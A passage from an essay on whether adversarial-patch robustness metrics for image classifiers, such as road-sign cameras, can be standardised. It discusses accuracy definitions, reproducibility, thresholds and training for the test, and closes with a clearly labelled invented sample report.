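The same program can fill a patch or make faint changes to the whole image, so the label "PGD" does not identify what the attacker changed. The card lists several reasons an attack may fail, including a patch of the wrong size or shape, or in the wrong place, and changes in lighting or orientation. Those conditions could explain the difference between the two rows, but the table omits them.

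The meaning of "accuracy" is also unclear. With 50 images and one label each, accuracy must be a multiple of 2%, so 81.67% is impossible. All four figures fit exactly if each image has 12 yes-or-no labels, with 490 and 400 correct out of 600 in the first row and 938 and 866 correct out of 1,200 in the second. The score would then be the share of labels that are correct, not the share of images, so one photograph could count as mostly correct.

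IBM's *Evaluation Metrics* page recommends measuring performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. It distinguishes robust accuracy, calculated on all samples, from adversarial accuracy, calculated only on samples that the model got right before the attack. It suggests subtracting either one from clean accuracy to indicate robustness, but this does not work for adversarial accuracy. If a classifier gets 80% of images right and an attack has no effect, adversarial accuracy is 100%, and the subtraction gives minus 20 points. A standard would need to specify which samples each accuracy is calculated on.

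### Four premises for a reportable metric

The argument for putting a patch metric in a standard can be set out as follows:

1. The quantity is well defined.
2. Different laboratories get the same value for the same classifier.
3. The value predicts how often the classifier will fail in use.
4. Someone can justify a pass mark.

If all four are true, a standard can set a minimum score. If only the fourth is false, it can still require manufacturers to publish the score. The third can also hold in a weaker form, in which the score ranks products correctly but doesn't predict their failure rates.

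A report can state the patch equation, the area of the patch and the choice of eligible images exactly. Most readers want to know the robust accuracy against the worst possible patch, which is well defined but usually impossible to calculate. A laboratory instead measures accuracy against the patches that one attack program found, so its result is defined by the procedure it used.

Engineers already accept quantities defined by a procedure. The Rockwell hardness of a metal, for example, is defined by the result of pressing a specified point into it with a specified force. A patch score could likewise be defined as "robust accuracy under program X, version 2, with 1,000 steps". This makes the first premise true but narrows what the number means. If researchers later find a stronger attack, the old score will still be a correct result of the old procedure but a poorer guide to security. Certified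 accuracy is less affected because a stronger patch attack cannot invalidate a correct proof, though it still depends on the defence, the test images and the permitted patch.

Results should be most reproducible with ready-made patches, because two laboratories that run the same classifier on the same stored images, with the same processing, should get almost identical results. If each laboratory draws its own 1,000 images from the same source and the true success rate is 40%, their results can easily differ by 4 percentage points by chance.

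Scores also vary with the random starting points used to optimise new patches and, in physical tests, with the printer, camera and weather. A standards committee could measure the combined variation by sending one classifier to several laboratories and publishing the spread of their results. If the scores ranged from 35% to 60%, whether the classifier met a pass mark of 50% would depend partly on which laboratory tested it. Such a trial would also reveal ambiguous formulas, such as the one for normalised area under the curve that two readers could correct in different ways.

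Agreement does not make a test informative, however. Every laboratory could obtain the same high score from the same weak attack.

There is some evidence that tests predict failures in use for individual classifiers, since AdvScene's simulated patches roughly matched printed ones overall. The evidence is weaker for different objects and complete products. The simple digital test in *REAP* did not reliably show which signs were easiest to attack, and published attacks mostly failed against commercial cars.

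A test can estimate failures per attack but not failures per year, because it can't measure how many people will try an attack. A company could use its camera records to estimate how often leaves or snow block the view. For attacks, last year's frequency may be a poor guide to next year's, because attackers respond to defences, publicity and what they might gain. The third premise is therefore easier to defend for accidental occlusion than for patches.

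A patch score can still help in choosing between two classifiers for the same product. If one does better at every plausible distance and patch size when each is tested against attacks made for it, that is a reason to choose it, even if nobody can predict the number of attacks. The reason is weaker if the better classifier changes with distance or patch size.

Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires organisations to justify their pass thresholds, which at least prevents them from choosing one after seeing the result. It also lets them start from baseline performance. A manufacturer could require a new model to be no worse than the one it replaces, or base the threshold on the accuracy of people viewing the same covered signs.

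But such comparisons do not show that the old model or the human viewers were good enough. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system faces and where it operates. It criticises the planned AI Act standards for covering all sectors without yet giving enough technical detail for particular uses. A 20% failure rate under attack might be harmless in a photo-sorting app but unacceptable in a checkpoint camera that uses the same classifier.

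The draft also lets the organisation choose the threshold. Two manufacturers could both declare their products "robust" even if one allowed a 5% failure rate and the other 50%. A single limit would make the results comparable, but the standard would then need evidence about a particular use. This is the least secure of the four premises. A committee writing a standard for all kinds of image classifier is poorly placed to supply that evidence, though a committee for road vehicles or access-control cameras would have a better chance.

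### Training for the test

Manufacturers can train their classifiers for a published test, and the score may then no longer predict failures in use. The retrained infrared classifier resisted the old patches but not new ones, so a test that reused the old patches would have shown a large improvement.

Some of this training is desirable, since a test should encourage manufacturers to build classifiers that cope with covered images. It becomes a problem when it improves results only on the published examples. Making a new patch against each submitted model reduces that risk, but requires access to the model and more computation. The manufacturer may still learn to defeat the specified attack program, for instance by making the model's gradients unusable.

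Secret test images help too, but they make it harder for other laboratories to check the result. A workable compromise is to publish the procedure and a practice set of images, keep another set secret for the official test, and release that set when a new one replaces it. Other laboratories could then repeat old results exactly, and new products would still be tested on unfamiliar images. The testing body would need to check that the old and new sets were about equally difficult.

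Certified accuracy prevents manufacturers from tuning a defence to particular patches, because the proof covers every patch of the permitted size. They could still tune it to that size. Publishing certified accuracy at several sizes would discourage this and show how quickly protection falls as patches grow.

### A sample report

The following example shows what a one-page report could contain. The classifier does not exist, and **all values are invented**.

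| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| System | Road-sign classifier "Example 1.0" with a double-masking defence, in 16-bit arithmetic |
| Images | 2,000 photographs of different signs, cropped so that the sign fills 224 by 224 pixels |
| Clean accuracy | 1,900 / 2,000 = 95% |
| Attacker's goal and knowledge | Any wrong class; full access to the classifier and its defence |
| Attacker budget | One opaque square with any pixel values, optimised anew for each image and size; 49 positions, each with 10 restarts of 1,000 steps |
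| Occlusion control | Grey square at the same 49 positions; an error at any position counts as a failure |
| Certified accuracy | 820 / 2,000 = 41% (95% interval 39–43%), for any square up to 32 by 32 pixels anywhere in the image |
| Threshold set before the test | Lower end of the interval for robust accuracy at 2.0% area must be above 45%, the score of the model being replaced |
| Result | Met (48%) |
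| Training | No images or patches from this test |
| Not tested | Several patches, long strips, semi-transparent patches, fog and darkness |

*Area curve (invented values).* The attacker may also use grey, so an image that fails with the grey square counts as failed under attack.

| Side in pixels | Patched area | Accuracy with grey | Robust accuracy | 95% interval | Conditional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
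| 16 | 0.5% | 94% | 75% | 73–77% | 20% |
| 32 | 2.0% | 92% | 50% | 48–52% | 46% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 85% | 25% | 23–27% | 71% |
| 64 | 8.2% | 75% | 12% | 11–14% | 84% |

A separate test, with invented values, uses one universal patch optimised over all the distances and angles in the table below. The patch is 8.6 cm wide, on signs 60 cm wide. Within each bin, distance and angle are sampled uniformly, in simulated daylight. Each bin contains 500 views of different signs, all of which the classifier labelled correctly with a grey patch. The table gives conditional success.

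| Distance | Under 15° | 15–45° |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 52% | 31% |
| 10–20 m | 68% | 44% |
| 20–40 m | 38% | 19% |

*Worst bin, measured again with 500 new views (invented):* 66%, with a 95% interval of 62–70% for this patch.

At 2% patched area, the imaginary classifier's true robust accuracy on these images lies between the certified 41% and the measured 50%. A grey patch of this size lowers accuracy by 3 points, and the adversarial pattern lowers it by another 42. At 8.2% patched area, grey alone lowers accuracy by 20 points, so hiding the sign causes more of the failures.

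An advertiser could quote several correct but very different numbers from this page. "The attack fails 81% of the time" applies to distant signs seen from an angle, while "the attack succeeds 84% of the time" applies to the largest patch in the other test. Both statements omit conditions given in the full report. Requiring anyone who quotes a score to include the patched area, the attacker and the viewing conditions would be a simple way to prevent this.

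Meeting the threshold in the example shows only that the new model passed a comparison with the old one. The new model still fails on half of the images at 2% area, which could be unacceptable in a car. Someone assessing a particular product would have to decide whether other sensors, a stored map or a human operator would catch those errors.

The laboratory should keep the result for every image, patch size and position in a file that accompanies the report. The report applies only to the version it names. Under the ISO/IEC draft, organisations should check whether new hardware or a change of arithmetic affects robustness. If the manufacturer of "Example 1.0" moved it from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, a tester would need to repeat the attacks and recalculate the certificates, because both depend on the exact predictions.
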